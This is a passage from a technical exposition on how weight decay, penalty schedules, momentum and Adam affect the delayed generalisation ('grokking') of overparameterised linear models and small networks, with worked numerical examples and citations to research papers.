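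### When the best λ is zero or negative

Hoerl and Kennard's proof that some positive penalty always beats none doesn't cover overparameterised models. Kobak and colleagues predicted ten clinical measurements from the activity of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats. With only 50 randomly chosen genes, a clearly positive penalty worked best. With all the genes, and so many more features than examples, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest cross-validated error for five of the ten measurements and nearly the lowest for four others.

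They explain this by proving that many weak features together already act as a penalty. They add q random features of variance k/q, unrelated to the labels, to any linear model and compute the minimum-norm exact fit. As q grows, the predictions converge to those of ridge regression with penalty k on the original features. This happens because the minimum-norm fit depends on the features only through ΦΦᵀ, the table of inner products between training examples. The random features' contributions to the inner product of two different examples cancel out, but the features add k to the inner product of each example with itself. This adds k to the diagonal of ΦΦᵀ, exactly as a ridge penalty does.

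This explains why, in the earlier example with ten strong features of variance 100 and 990 weak ones of variance 1, the model keeps 91% of each strong weight without weight decay. The weak features add about 990 to the diagonal, which for n = 100 is equivalent to a λ of 9.9, so the model should keep 100/(100 + 9.9), or 91%, of each strong weight. Any positive λ shrinks the strong weights further.

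The best explicit penalty should therefore be the ideal total penalty minus what the weak features already supply, and *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives a formula of this form. In the example, the ideal total is 10 times the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, so the formula gives a negative penalty once the signal is about as strong as the noise.

That is too optimistic for 990 weak features. The exact asymptotic error in Wu and Xu (2020), *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, puts the change of sign at a signal about 15 times as strong as the noise. The difference arises because the weak features also absorb some noise and carry it into predictions on new inputs, an effect that vanishes only if there are far more of them. Without noise, the same calculation gives these test errors, as a share of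 the zero function's:

| λ | Final test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97% |
| −2.5 | 0.54% |
| −4.6 (the best) | 0.27% |

Wu and Xu prove the general rule in the limit where m and n grow in proportion. The best λ is negative when the noise is low and the target relies mostly on high-variance directions. It is never negative if all features have equal variance, if the target has no preferred direction, or if there are fewer weights than examples. On MNIST, with 2,000 random Fourier features and 64 training images, Kobak and colleagues also found a negative best λ, about −1.25 in the units used here. They left out 20 of their 100 training sets because a small eigenvalue made the error blow up within the range of λ they tried.

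*Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) studies the simplest way to enlarge the weights, multiplying the minimum-norm interpolator by a constant above 1, and identifies the condition under which this helps when there is no noise. The training examples reveal only part of the target. If the seen and unseen parts tend to push the prediction the same way on new inputs, enlarging the seen part makes up for some of the missing part. In the example with ten strong features, multiplying by 1.10 would cut the error from 0.97% to 0.19% of the zero function's, which is lower than any negative λ achieves. A negative λ does worse because it most inflates the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which matter least here.

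The same condition explains why Timmermans and Alvarez's equation gives only positive values of λ. They evaluate predictions on the training inputs, where the unseen part of the target contributes nothing, so there is nothing to compensate for.

Negative weight decay has two practical problems. Each step multiplies the unseen weights by 1 − ηλ, which is now above 1, so any random starting value grows without limit and training has to start from zero. Also, λ must stay above −λ_min⁺(G), or the seen weights diverge too. In the example, that limit is about −4.8, so λ can't reach the −9.9 needed to cancel the weak features' penalty.

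Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*, shows that this shortfall is typical and avoids it by going past the limit and stopping early. The update starts from zero and adds a growth term instead of decay, and Zhao uses held-out data to choose both the strength of the growth and the number of steps. For a few equally strong features and many equally weak ones, Zhao proves that this method's error is of the order of the ratio of weak to strong variance. No stable negative λ can do better than the order of the square root of that ratio.

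### Changing λ during training

For a clean, well-aligned target, the constant λ that gives the best final model is zero or negative, so it never removes the random starting weights.

Changing λ during training can separate the two roles of weight decay. After t steps, the unseen part of the weights equals its starting value times the product of all the factors 1 − ηλ, in any order. The seen part soon stops depending on earlier values of λ and settles at a point set by the latest one. So decay should be strong at the start and weak at the end.

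In the two-weight model with true weights (2, 0), no noise, and starting weights (3, 4), a fixed λ of 0.01 takes about 3,700 steps to bring the test error below 0.01. Using λ = 1 for 50 steps and then switching decay off does this by step 73. The strong decay cuts the unseen weight from 4 to 0.02 but holds the seen weight at 1, so the model misses its training label by 1. The seen weight recovers once decay stops. Both runs end with an error of about 0.0004, because the fixed λ leaves the seen weight 0.02 too low and the schedule permanently leaves the unseen weight at 0.02.

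The phase of strong decay does no lasting harm here because the features are fixed and training can restore every weight that the data constrains. In a model that learns its features, strong decay can permanently erase a feature. Starting from zero would also give at least as much gain without the strong phase.

With noisy labels, switching decay off at the end of training is a mistake unless the best λ is zero or below. In the Gaussian example with σ = 0.1, a model trained to convergence with λ = 0.1 has a test error of 0.00099. If decay then stops, the seen weights fit the noise over the next few hundred steps, and the error doubles to 0.0020. Lowering λ to its best value and keeping it there works better.

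Kassing, Weissmann and Döring (2025), in *Controlling the Flow*, work out how fast λ may fall if training is to reach the minimum-norm solution exactly. The sum of ηλ over all steps must be infinite. If the sum were 3, about 5% of the starting weights' component in the unseen directions would remain however long training ran. λ must also go to zero, or the shortfall in the seen directions remains. For stochastic gradient descent they prove convergence when the learning rate falls as k^(−q) and λ as k^(−p), with k the step number, p below q, and p + q below 1. Their analysis covers noise in the gradients, not in the labels. If the labels are noisy, the minimum-norm solution that their schedule reaches fits the noise exactly.

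Some evidence from language models suggests that early decay can lower the final loss more than constant decay. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) compares schedules at two model sizes, 162M and 405M, with the Muon optimiser. At the larger size, the final loss was 3.054 without decay, 3.046 with the best constant decay, 3.029 with decay for only the first 10% of training, and 3.026 with decay that faded to zero over the first 20%. At the smaller size, the best schedule faded over the whole run. The runs differ in starting decay strength and total shrinkage, so they don't isolate the effect of timing. The gains may also have little to do with shrinking parameters along unseen directions, since a language model in pretraining is usually far from fitting its data exactly.

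## How the optimiser changes the rate of shrinkage

Nearly every run so far has used plain gradient descent on the whole training set. Most people instead compute each step from a small random batch of examples, and they add momentum or use Adam. Using batches doesn't affect how the unseen part of the weights shrinks. Momentum can speed up the shrinkage tenfold or leave it unchanged, depending on where the decay enters the update. Adam can push weights back into the unseen directions.

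### Mini-batches

Each batch gradient, like the full gradient, is a linear combination of training feature vectors, so it can't move the weights along an unseen direction. *Direction Matters* (2020) notes this for least squares without decay. With decay, each step therefore multiplies the unseen part of the weights by exactly 1 − ηλ, whichever batches are drawn.

This count is in steps, not passes over the data. With 100 examples and batches of 10, the unseen part takes as many steps to decay as it does with full batches, but only a tenth as many passes.

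Kim leaves mini-batches out of the theory because their noise could act along the unseen directions and compete with the decay. Mini-batch noise has no component along those directions in a linear model, but it can in a network whose features change during training, because the seen directions then change too.

Training in batches lowers the limit on the learning rate. For the zero target, the contraction proof works batch by batch, and each batch has its own version of G. If no feature vector is longer than b, every batch satisfies the proof's condition when η ≤ 2/(b² + 2λ). In the Gaussian experiments of Xu and colleagues, b² is about 1.5, so the proof covers learning rates only up to about 1.33, whereas the full-batch limit is about 114. So with small batches, a very large learning rate is no longer a safe way to shorten the wait.

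For other targets, the average gradient balances the decay at the ridge solution, but the gradient of each batch does not, so the seen part of the weights jitters around that solution. The jitter is small when λ is small, because an overparameterised model with weak decay fits every label almost exactly, even the noisy ones, so each example's gradient is close to zero at the ridge solution.

### Momentum

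Momentum gives the weights a velocity v, which keeps a fraction β of its value from one step to the next:

v ← βv − η × (gradient of the penalised loss)

θ ← θ + v

Let q be the component of θ along an unseen direction. The data add nothing to the velocity in that direction, so the only force on q is the decay, −ηλq. The velocity along it is the last change in q, so Kim eliminates it and gets

q_{k+1} = (1 + β − ηλ)q_k − βq_{k−1}

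Kim assumes full batches, but the recursion holds for mini-batches too, because it relies only on the data gradient having no unseen component.

Substituting q_k = ρ^k turns the recursion into a quadratic, ρ² − (1 + β − ηλ)ρ + β = 0. Its larger root sets the long-run rate:

ρ₀ = ½[(1 + β − ηλ) + √((1 + β − ηλ)² − 4β)]

The other root is β/ρ₀, and its contribution dies out quickly. When ηλ is much smaller than (1 − β)², 1 − ρ₀ is close to ηλ/(1 − β), so shrinking q from its starting value to ε takes about

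(1 − β)/(ηλ) × ln(starting value/ε)

steps. The factor 1 − β has a simple origin. Each small pull of size ηλq stays in the velocity and acts again at strength β, then β², and so on, so it eventually moves the weight by ηλq/(1 − β).

In the two-weight model with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, momentum of β = 0.9 cuts the half-life of the second weight from 693 steps to 62. The half-life is shortest, about 22 steps, at β ≈ 0.94, and rises to 138 at β = 0.99. It rises because once ηλ exceeds (1 − √β)², the characteristic roots of the update are complex. The weight then oscillates around zero, and its swings shrink by a factor of √β per step, whatever the value of λ.

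The first weight, which the data constrain, is already in the oscillating regime at β = 0.9. It shrinks by a factor of 0.949 per step, more slowly than the 0.899 of plain gradient descent. Momentum therefore narrows the gap between fitting and generalising by slowing fitting and speeding up generalisation.

### Coupled and decoupled decay

In the update above, the decay is part of the gradient and passes through the velocity. This is coupled decay. Decoupled decay keeps the penalty out of the velocity and shrinks the weights directly:

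v ← βv − η × (gradient of the unpenalised loss)

θ ← θ + v − ηλθ

Coupled and decoupled weight decay are the same for plain gradient descent. With momentum, the velocity under decoupled decay receives nothing along an unseen direction. If it starts at zero in that direction, it stays at zero, and the unseen part of the parameters shrinks by a factor of exactly 1 − ηλ per step, as it would without momentum. At the same settings, decoupled decay is therefore slower than coupled decay by a factor of about 1/(1 − β).

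The table shows the two-weight model with the zero target, starting at (3, 4) with zero velocity.

| Method | Training loss stays below 0.01 from step | Test error below 0.01 at step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 29 | 3,688 |
| Momentum 0.9, coupled decay | 52 | 341 |
| Momentum 0.9, decoupled decay | 52 | 3,688 |

Coupled and decoupled decay differ in where the weights settle as well as in speed. At its fixed point, the decoupled update gives the ridge solution for a decay strength of (1 − β)λ instead of λ. If the label is 2, the first weight settles at 1.980 with coupled decay and at 1.998 with decoupled decay. The same λ is therefore a weaker penalty in the decoupled form, and dividing it by 1 − β gives the same end point and nearly the same speed as coupled decay. Kim warns that software libraries order the decay and the velocity update in various ways, so the factor of 1 − β applies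 only to the rules as written here.

### Kim's checks in a sixty-weight model

Kim tested these formulas in the synthetic model described earlier, with η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95. The rates below are per step, and the half-lives follow from the predicted rates.

| Part of the weights | Predicted rate | Measured rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, coupled decay | 2.565 × 10⁻² | 2.557 × 10⁻² | 27 steps |
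| Unseen, coupled decay | 2.0847 × 10⁻³ | 2.0847 × 10⁻³ | 332 steps |
| Unseen, decoupled decay | 1.00005 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00005 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,931 steps |

The two unseen rates differ by a factor of 20.8, while the approximation 1/(1 − β) gives 20.

Kim then ran 36 combinations of three decay strengths, three learning rates and four values of β from 0.5 to 0.95. The measured rates matched the exact root to within 0.01%, and the number of steps needed to shrink the unseen part ten-thousandfold matched to within 2.2%. The approximate law is less accurate when ηλ is close to the threshold for oscillation. At the most extreme setting (η = 0.1, λ = 0.003, β = 0.95), it gives a rate of 0.0060 per step, while the exact root gives 0.0069.

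For the rescaling test mentioned earlier, Kim paused training at step 3,000 and multiplied the active unseen part of the weights by a factor c between 0.03 and 30. Kim scaled the velocity along those directions by the same factor, because a mismatch would have caused a transient. No training prediction changed by more than 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The delay shifted by 479.674 × ln c steps, as predicted, so making this part ten times larger adds about 1,100 steps.

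The six-digit agreement in Kim's experiments confirms only the algebra and the code, because the model is linear and the runs are deterministic. It can't show that a neural network follows the same law, which Kim tested in a separate modular-addition experiment.

### Why Adam breaks the argument

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far per step as weights with large gradients. Coupled decay adds λθ to the gradient before this division, while AdamW, the decoupled version, shrinks the weights separately.

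The gradient is a linear combination of the training feature vectors, but rescaling its coordinates by different amounts usually produces a vector that is not. Shah, Basu and colleagues (2020) analyse such rescaled updates in *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* and find that they can move the weights out of the span of the data.

The running example does not show this because its unseen direction is the axis of the second weight. The data gradient for that weight is always zero, so rescaling it has no effect, and AdamW still multiplies that weight by 0.999 at each step. Suppose instead that the single training example has features (2, 1) and label 3, and that both weights start at zero. The unseen direction is now (1, −2), and the starting weights have no component along it.

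The gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves along (2, 1) to the minimum-norm interpolator, (1.2, 0.6). The second weight's gradient is always half the first's, but Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels this difference if we ignore the tiny constant in the denominator. Both weights then move by the same amount at every step, along (1, 1), until the model fits its example at (1, 1). This solution is the minimum-norm weights plus (−0.2, 0.4), an unseen component of length 0.45 that was absent at the start.

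AdamW's decay doesn't remove this component. It shrinks both weights, the prediction drops below 3, and the next gradient steps push the weights back up along (1, 1). From any other starting point, the difference between the two weights shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, so there is still a slow phase, but it leads to (1, 1) instead of (1.2, 0.6). With several training examples, the relative sizes of the gradients change during training, and the gradient steps may affect every direction in weight space.

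Whether this raises test error depends on the true weights. If they are (1.2, 0.6) and the test features are uncorrelated with unit variance, Adam's solution has a test error of 0.2 and the minimum-norm solution has none. If they are (1, 1), Adam's solution has no test error and the minimum-norm solution has an error of 0.2. Shah and colleagues found both outcomes in a regression with 50 weights. Adagrad, a relative of Adam that also rescales the step for each weight, had a lower test error than gradient descent with 10 examples (76.9 against 81.6) and a higher one with 40 (19.6 against 18.6). When the researchers projected Adagrad's steps back onto the span of the data, its test errors nearly matched those of gradient descent, at 81.7 and 18.7.

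Shah and colleagues prove that, with coupled decay, any positive rescaling leads to the ridge solution if the learning rate is small enough relative to the largest rescaling factor. Adam with a constant learning rate may not meet this condition, because its rescaling factors grow as the gradients shrink. An and Huo (2026) show in *A Polyak–Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam with Momentum* that a modified Adam, whose averages cover longer periods over time, reaches the ridge solution. They note that the end point of AdamW depends on the rescaling, and they leave that case open.

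But with coupled decay, λ no longer sets the delay. In the original two-weight model, the second weight's gradient is now only λθ₂, so λ cancels when Adam divides the gradient by its typical size. In the simplest version of Adam, which keeps no running averages and uses only the sign of each gradient, the second weight drops by 0.1 per step and reaches zero in 40 steps for any positive λ. For weights that also get large gradients from the data, those gradients dominate the denominator and the decay barely acts, which is one reason Loshchilov and Hutter proposed decoupling it.

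### Contraction plus growth

AdamW still satisfies the weaker bound mentioned earlier, which allows for some growth at each step. Hidajat and colleagues prove it for any optimiser with decoupled decay whose rescaled step, before multiplying by η, has length at most B. Expanding the squared length of a weight matrix W gives a cross term that may point outwards. They use half of the decay to absorb it. For small ηλ, their result is approximately

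‖W_{t+1}‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W_t‖² + ηB²/λ

This brings ‖W‖ down only to about B/λ. For AdamW, B is taken to be the square root of the number of entries in W, on the assumption that no entry of the step exceeds 1. This is slightly too optimistic, because with Adam's default settings an entry can reach about 7.3 if its gradient keeps growing for many steps, but the difference changes only the constant.

Muon makes all the singular values of each step roughly equal and has a much smaller B, about the square root of the shorter side of W. For a 128 × 512 matrix and λ = 1, the bound on ‖W‖ is about 256 for AdamW and 11 for Muon. In the two-weight model with AdamW and λ = 0.01, the bound is 141. The weights start with a norm of 5, so we can't tell from the bound whether they shrink.

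Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove a similar lemma for the norm itself. If every step has length at most 1 in some norm, the amount by which the weights' norm exceeds 1/λ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηλt). They also prove that if full-batch AdamW converges on a convex loss, and β₁ (the decay rate of its gradient average) is no larger than β₂ (the decay rate of its squared-gradient average), it minimises the unpenalised training loss subject to no weight exceeding 1/λ in size. In overparameterised regression with a small λ, many exact fits satisfy that limit, and the theorem doesn't imply that AdamW converges to one with small weights.

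This limit helps to explain a result from Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), who trained a small transformer on modular addition with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. AdamW typically fit the training data within 800 steps, while stochastic gradient descent never did and its weights collapsed to almost zero. In stochastic gradient descent, only the raw gradient counteracts the decay, and it can be tiny. AdamW rescales the gradient, so at λ = 1 the weights can still reach a size of up to about 1.

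With AdamW, the growth term remains significant after memorisation, contrary to what Hidajat and colleagues assume, because AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size, which cancels the effect of a small gradient. According to *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, the rescaled gradient term stays of order one. If the steps point in random directions relative to the weights, the squared norm levels off near ηC/(2λ), where C is the mean squared length of a step before it is multiplied by η. For the 128 × 512 matrix with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and C at its nominal maximum, this gives a norm of about 6, far below the worst case of 256.

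Measurements of how fast AdamW shrinks the weights differ. Truong and colleagues fitted an exponential to the squared norm in ten runs and found a rate of 0.0014 per step. Decay alone shrinks the squared norm at a rate of about 2ηλ, or 0.002, per step, so the measured shrinkage is about 30% slower, as one would expect if gradient steps add some length back. Truong and colleagues describe it as 1.4 times faster because they take the rate for decay alone to be ηλ = 0.001. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports fitted rates between 8 and 19 times ηλ, using a model that lets the norm settle at a non-zero level. None of these papers derives the factor from AdamW's update rule, so for now predicting the delay under AdamW requires a measured rate, not just ηλ.

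## Delays without weight decay, and decay that removes the signal

In every delay so far, the test error fell only after weight decay had shrunk the unseen part of the weights. With λ = 0 that part never changes, so an overparameterised model with random starting weights normally keeps the resulting error permanently. But the test error can still fall late without decay if some of the seen directions have very small eigenvalues.

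### Slow directions that the data do constrain

Without decay, each step multiplies the component of θ − θ* along an eigenvector of G by 1 − ηh, where h is the eigenvalue. Suppose this component starts at size d and the test features are uncorrelated with unit variance. After t steps it adds

hd²(1 − ηh)^(2t) to the training error

d²(1 − ηh)^(2t) to the test error

When h is tiny, a large mistake along this direction barely raises the training error, and the gradient that would correct it is small for the same reason. Late in training, when the slowest direction dominates both errors, the test error is 1/h times the training error and both fall at the same rate. The test error therefore reaches any given threshold later than the training error, by about

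ln(1/h)/(2ηh) steps

The two-weight model can show a delay without weight decay if it has two training examples, with features (1.414, 0) and (0, 0.0447). G then has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, so the training data constrain both weights. With the zero target, starting weights (3, 4), η = 0.1 and no decay, the training loss drops below 0.01 at step 37, but the test error does so only at step 36,887. The test error took the same number of steps in the one-example model with λ = 0.001, because 1 − ηh and 1 − ηλ are equal when h = λ = 0.001.

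The two delays end in different places, however. Weight decay moves an unseen weight to zero, while the data move a slow seen weight to its true value. If the true weights are (2, 3), the model with two examples and no decay ends with no test error, whereas the model with one example and weight decay ended with an error of 9. Adding decay to the two-example model makes the second weight settle sooner, but at the wrong value:

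| λ | Half-life of the second weight's approach | Second weight ends at | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,931 steps | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 6,301 steps | 2.73 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 3,466 steps | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.01 | 630 steps | 0.27 | 7.44 |

### Nearly as many weights as examples

Random data produce many slow directions when n is close to m. Levi and colleagues (ICLR 2024) used this to get grokking in plain linear regression. Their inputs are m independent standard normal features, the target is noiseless, and the true weights and starting weights are random vectors of about the same length. The test error starts at 1, half from the starting weights and half from the target.

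For large n and m with a fixed ratio r = m/n, the eigenvalues of G lie between (1 − √r)² and (1 + √r)², apart from zeros when r exceeds 1. At r = 0.1 the range is 0.47 to 1.73, so all directions learn at similar speeds. At r = 0.9 it is 0.0026 to 3.80, and the fastest direction learns more than a thousand times as fast as the slowest. Levi and colleagues assume that the initial error is spread evenly over the eigenvectors. The training error is then the average of he^(−2ηht) over the eigenvalues, and the test error is the average of e^(−2ηht). For r below 1 they derive a delay of

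ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (η(1 − √r)²) steps

which is the single-direction formula above with the smallest eigenvalue as h. (Their loss has no factor of ½, so their learning rate of 0.01 is 0.02 here.)

The delay grows without limit as r approaches 1. At r = 0.9 the formula gives about 56,000 steps, but it assumes a vanishingly small error threshold. In the paper's experiments, which have 1,000 weights, a prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below 0.001, and the delay is the time between reaching 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy. Solving the paper's loss formulas for that threshold puts 95% training accuracy near step 2,400 and 95% test accuracy near step 22,900, a delay of about 20,500 steps.

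Larger starting weights don't lengthen this delay when the threshold is small, because the training and test errors are both limited by the same slow direction. But with weight decay and unseen directions, larger starting weights delay the drop in test error much more than the drop in training error.

If the number of weights m exceeds the number of examples n, the test error without decay levels off at 1 − n/m, which is a third at r = 1.5. So this model generalises late without decay only if there are at least as many examples as weights. More generally, the number of examples should be compared with the number of directions that affect predictions, which can be smaller than the number of weights. Kim's synthetic model has 60 weights but only 20 such directions, so with 22 examples it would be overparameterised and could still generalise late without decay.

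Levi and colleagues analyse weight decay, although Xu and colleagues list its absence among the differences between that work and their own. At r = 0.9, Levi and colleagues try strengths that correspond to λ = 0.000005, 0.0005 and 0.005 here. For the largest, their formula gives a final test error of 0.004, which limits test accuracy to about 38% even though the model fits its training examples. This λ is larger than the smallest eigenvalue of G, so it removes most of the signal in the slowest directions.

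For m > n, their general formula gives a final test error with decay of half the original plateau, which is a sixth at r = 1.5. Decay removes the half that comes from the starting weights and leaves the half that comes from the target. They write that the late-time behaviour with decay is the same as for m < n, where the final test error is of order λ², but this can't be right because decay does not recover the unseen part of the target.

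Xu and colleagues also say that the analysis "lacks formal guarantees", which is fair. Levi and colleagues use continuous time, spread the initial error evenly, replace the eigenvalues with their large-size limit and expand for late times, without bounding the error of any of these steps. The approximations are least reliable near r = 1, where the formula gives an infinite delay, although a finite Gaussian dataset has a smallest eigenvalue above zero and therefore a finite delay. The formulas for single directions hold for any data without these approximations. The predicted loss curves match the experiments closely with no fitted parameters.

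### Does regression need weight decay to grok?

Boursier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, grokking "cannot occur in regression tasks unless weight decay is used". Levi and colleagues define grokking differently, which may explain why their paper seems to contradict this claim.

Boursier and colleagues define grokking as a training loss that falls to zero and stays there while the test loss improves. At zero training loss the gradient of the squared error is also zero, so gradient descent without decay stops changing the parameters. Their formal version compares two limits. One trains to the end with a fixed λ and then lets λ go to zero, and the other sets λ to zero first and then trains to the end. Grokking occurs when the results differ. They differ in ridge regression with unseen directions, unless the run starts without an unseen component. In the linear model with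 m < n, both limits give the true weights, so the slow run at r = 0.9 is not grokking in this sense. Boursier and colleagues assume that all non-zero curvatures exceed some fixed constant. As λ goes to zero, even the slowest seen direction therefore converges long before decay begins to matter, and its whole delay falls within what they call the fast phase.

Levi and colleagues only require the training error to fall below a small threshold before the test error does. The remaining training error keeps changing the weights, which can still reduce the test error a great deal. Xu and colleagues also define t1 and t2 by thresholds, so the run at r = 0.9 would count as grokking by their definition.

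A threshold is closer to what experimenters measure, since no run reaches exactly zero loss. But the exact-fit definition isolates the delay due to unseen directions, which grows without limit as λ goes to zero. The delay without decay, by contrast, is limited by the smallest eigenvalue for a given dataset.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, a two-layer network learns a quadratic function by plain gradient descent with no regularisation. The network first fits the data with a mostly linear function, which raises the test loss. The test loss falls only after one or two thousand passes over the data, while the norm of the weights increases. For the untrained network, linear functions have an eigenvalue of 1/D, where D is the number of inputs, and quadratic functions have an eigenvalue proportional to 1/D². The network therefore learns the target slowly at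 first, but unlike a linear model, it can also change its features.

There is less disagreement about classification. Boursier and colleagues accept that grokking can occur there without weight decay, and *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) finds it without regularisation when the data are close to the point where a straight boundary can just separate the classes.

### A weak useful feature among many useless ones

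Gning and Dohmatob study a classifier trained with squared loss in which the delay comes from a weak feature. Each label y is +1 or −1 at random. One feature equals εy, so its sign always gives the label, but ε is small. (In this model ε is the strength of the feature, not an error threshold.) The other d features, z₁ to z_d, are nuisance features, independent standard normal noise unrelated to the label. The model predicts

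f = uv·εy + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

and training changes u, v and the nuisance weights w, with decay λ on all of them. Let α = εuv be the useful coefficient. The model is perfect when α = 1 and w = 0, and its test accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below α/‖w‖.

Nuisance features can't help on new inputs, but they can fit many of the training labels by chance. Let q be the share of the labels' mean square that they leave unfitted, which is about 1 − d/n when λ is small. In the main experiments n = 400 and d = 360, so q is about 0.1. When α starts at 0.1, the nuisance weights soon raise training accuracy above 99.9%, while test accuracy is about 51%. The training error is still about 0.08 at this stage, so the model fits the signs of the labels but not their exact values. This fit is enough for Gning and Dohmatob's definition of grokking, which uses accuracy, but not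 for Boursier and colleagues' definition.

Once the nuisance weights have settled, and if u and v start out equal, the useful coefficient follows

dα/dt = 2α(εq(1 − α) − λ)

where one unit of time is 1/η steps. Even with λ = 0, α grows slowly because ε is small. The growth rate is also proportional to α itself, so learning speeds up as it proceeds. A model with fixed features can't do this, since the error along each direction shrinks by the same fraction at every step. Part of the late jump here is therefore a real acceleration, not an effect of the accuracy measure.

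For d = 360, the nuisance weights have length about 3(1 − α), so a test accuracy of 95% requires α to reach 0.83. With ε = 0.01, a starting α of 0.1 and no decay, the predicted time is about 1,900 units, or 3,800 steps at the learning rate of 0.5 used in the gradient descent runs. Gning and Dohmatob's measured times agree well with their formula, including its prediction that the delay grows with the logarithm of the starting value of 1/α. Starting with α ten times smaller therefore adds about 1,150 units.

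### How decay deletes a feature

Decay acts on u and v separately, but its effect on their product is different. Since u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, with equality when |u| = |v|, the cheapest way to produce a given α costs

(λ/2)(u² + v²) = λ|uv| = (λ/ε)|α|

This is an L1 penalty on α, proportional to its absolute value. An L2 penalty on α itself would flatten out near zero, but this one has the slope λ/ε however small α is. When the nuisance weights have adjusted to α, the rest of the penalised loss is (q/2)(1 − α)², which pulls α upwards with a force of at most q for α ≥ 0. If λ/ε is at least q, the penalty wins everywhere and α ends at exactly zero. Otherwise the two forces balance at 1 − λ/(εq). Both cases fit in one formula,

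final α = (1 − λ/(εq))₊

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero.

If a single weight v multiplied the useful feature, the penalty would be quadratic in α and the final value would be ε²q/(ε²q + λ), which never reaches zero. For a weak feature, though, a single weight can keep less of the signal than the product does. With ε = 0.01, q = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the single weight keeps 9% and the product keeps 90%. The product keeps more of the signal when λ is small, but loses all of it at a finite λ.

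An L1 penalty can also help, as in Kur and colleagues' sparse regression problems. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) finds that with ordinary weight decay on sparse targets, test error changes abruptly, but the change isn't generalisation.

The next table applies Gning and Dohmatob's formulas to n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, with q = 0.1 and a starting α of 0.1.

| λ | Final α | Final test accuracy | Time to reach 95% |
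|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1,900 |
| 0.00005 | 0.95 | over 99.9% | 2,150 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 99.9% | 2,540 |
| 0.0002 | 0.8 | 91% | never |
| 0.001 | about 0 | about 50% | never |

Here decay lengthens the delay, whereas in ridge regression more decay always shortened the wait for the unseen weights. The time to reach 95% goes to infinity as λ approaches about 0.00017 from below, and beyond that point the model never reaches 95%.

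In the experiments with ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the model fits its training data but never reaches 95% accuracy on new inputs. With ε = 0.1 and the same λ, it reaches 95%, because the critical decay strength is proportional to ε. The critical strength also falls steeply as d approaches n, because q shrinks and the norm of the nuisance weights grows, so α has to end closer to 1. By the formula, going from 360 to 395 nuisance features lowers the critical strength about twentyfold. With 395 nuisance features and a very weak signal, even λ = 0.00001 keeps test accuracy below 95%, while the run without decay reaches it.

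### More nuisance features than examples

If d exceeds n, the nuisance weights can fit every training label, so q is zero when λ is zero. Once they do, no training error remains to make α grow, and decay shrinks α at a rate of about 2λ. Gning and Dohmatob show that when the signal is weak, α ends at zero and test accuracy is 50%.

Their formula for the final α also shows how weak the signal has to be. When λ is small and positive, q is not exactly zero but about λn/(d − n − 1). Substituting this cancels λ and gives

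final α ≈ (1 − (d − n − 1)/(εn))₊

For small λ, the strength of the decay affects only how soon the signal disappears. The useful feature survives if ε is larger than about d/n − 1, which is 0.1 for n = 400 and d = 440. At ε = 0.2, α ends near 0.5, and the test accuracy is only about 63%.

Weight decay can remove the signal because it selects the exact fit with the smallest norm. Using the weak feature requires large values of u and v, so spreading the fit over many nuisance weights gives a smaller norm. The resulting fit predicts new labels no better than chance.

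Decay can even undo generalisation. With ε = 0.01, d = 440, α starting at 0.9 and the nuisance weights starting at length 1, test accuracy is about 98% after the model has fitted its labels. Without decay it stays there, but with any small positive λ it falls to 50%, while the training error stays close to zero. If α starts at 0.1, test accuracy is close to chance with or without decay. All of Gning and Dohmatob's experiments have fewer nuisance features than examples, so the only evidence for this case is mathematical.

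Trained networks also show an upper limit on useful decay. On modular addition with AdamW, Truong and colleagues ran ten networks at each of eight decay strengths:

| λ | Networks that generalised |
|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 at each strength |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 | 10 of 10 at each strength |
| 2 | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at the two ends probably have different causes. At λ = 0.01 the squared norm of the weights had only fallen from about 14,700 to 11,900, so those networks may have needed more time. At λ = 2 it had dropped to about 600 by the time the networks fitted their training data, and the three that generalised took about 44,000 steps, compared with 2,100 at λ = 1. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) predicts this slowdown for networks trained with squared loss, with feature learning slowing logarithmically near a critical decay strength, as the growth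 of α does in Gning and Dohmatob's model. It also predicts that stronger decay can prevent the network from fitting its training data. An 84 by 90 grid of networks trained on modular addition, with varying learning rates and decay strengths, reproduced the predicted regions.

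## What carries over to neural networks

When a network trains all its layers, the gradient of each training prediction changes as the weights move, so a direction that is unseen at one step can become seen later. For one large family of networks, the norm bound still holds and the test error on a zero target still eventually vanishes, but the proof of a long delay no longer works.

### Outputs that scale as a power of the weights

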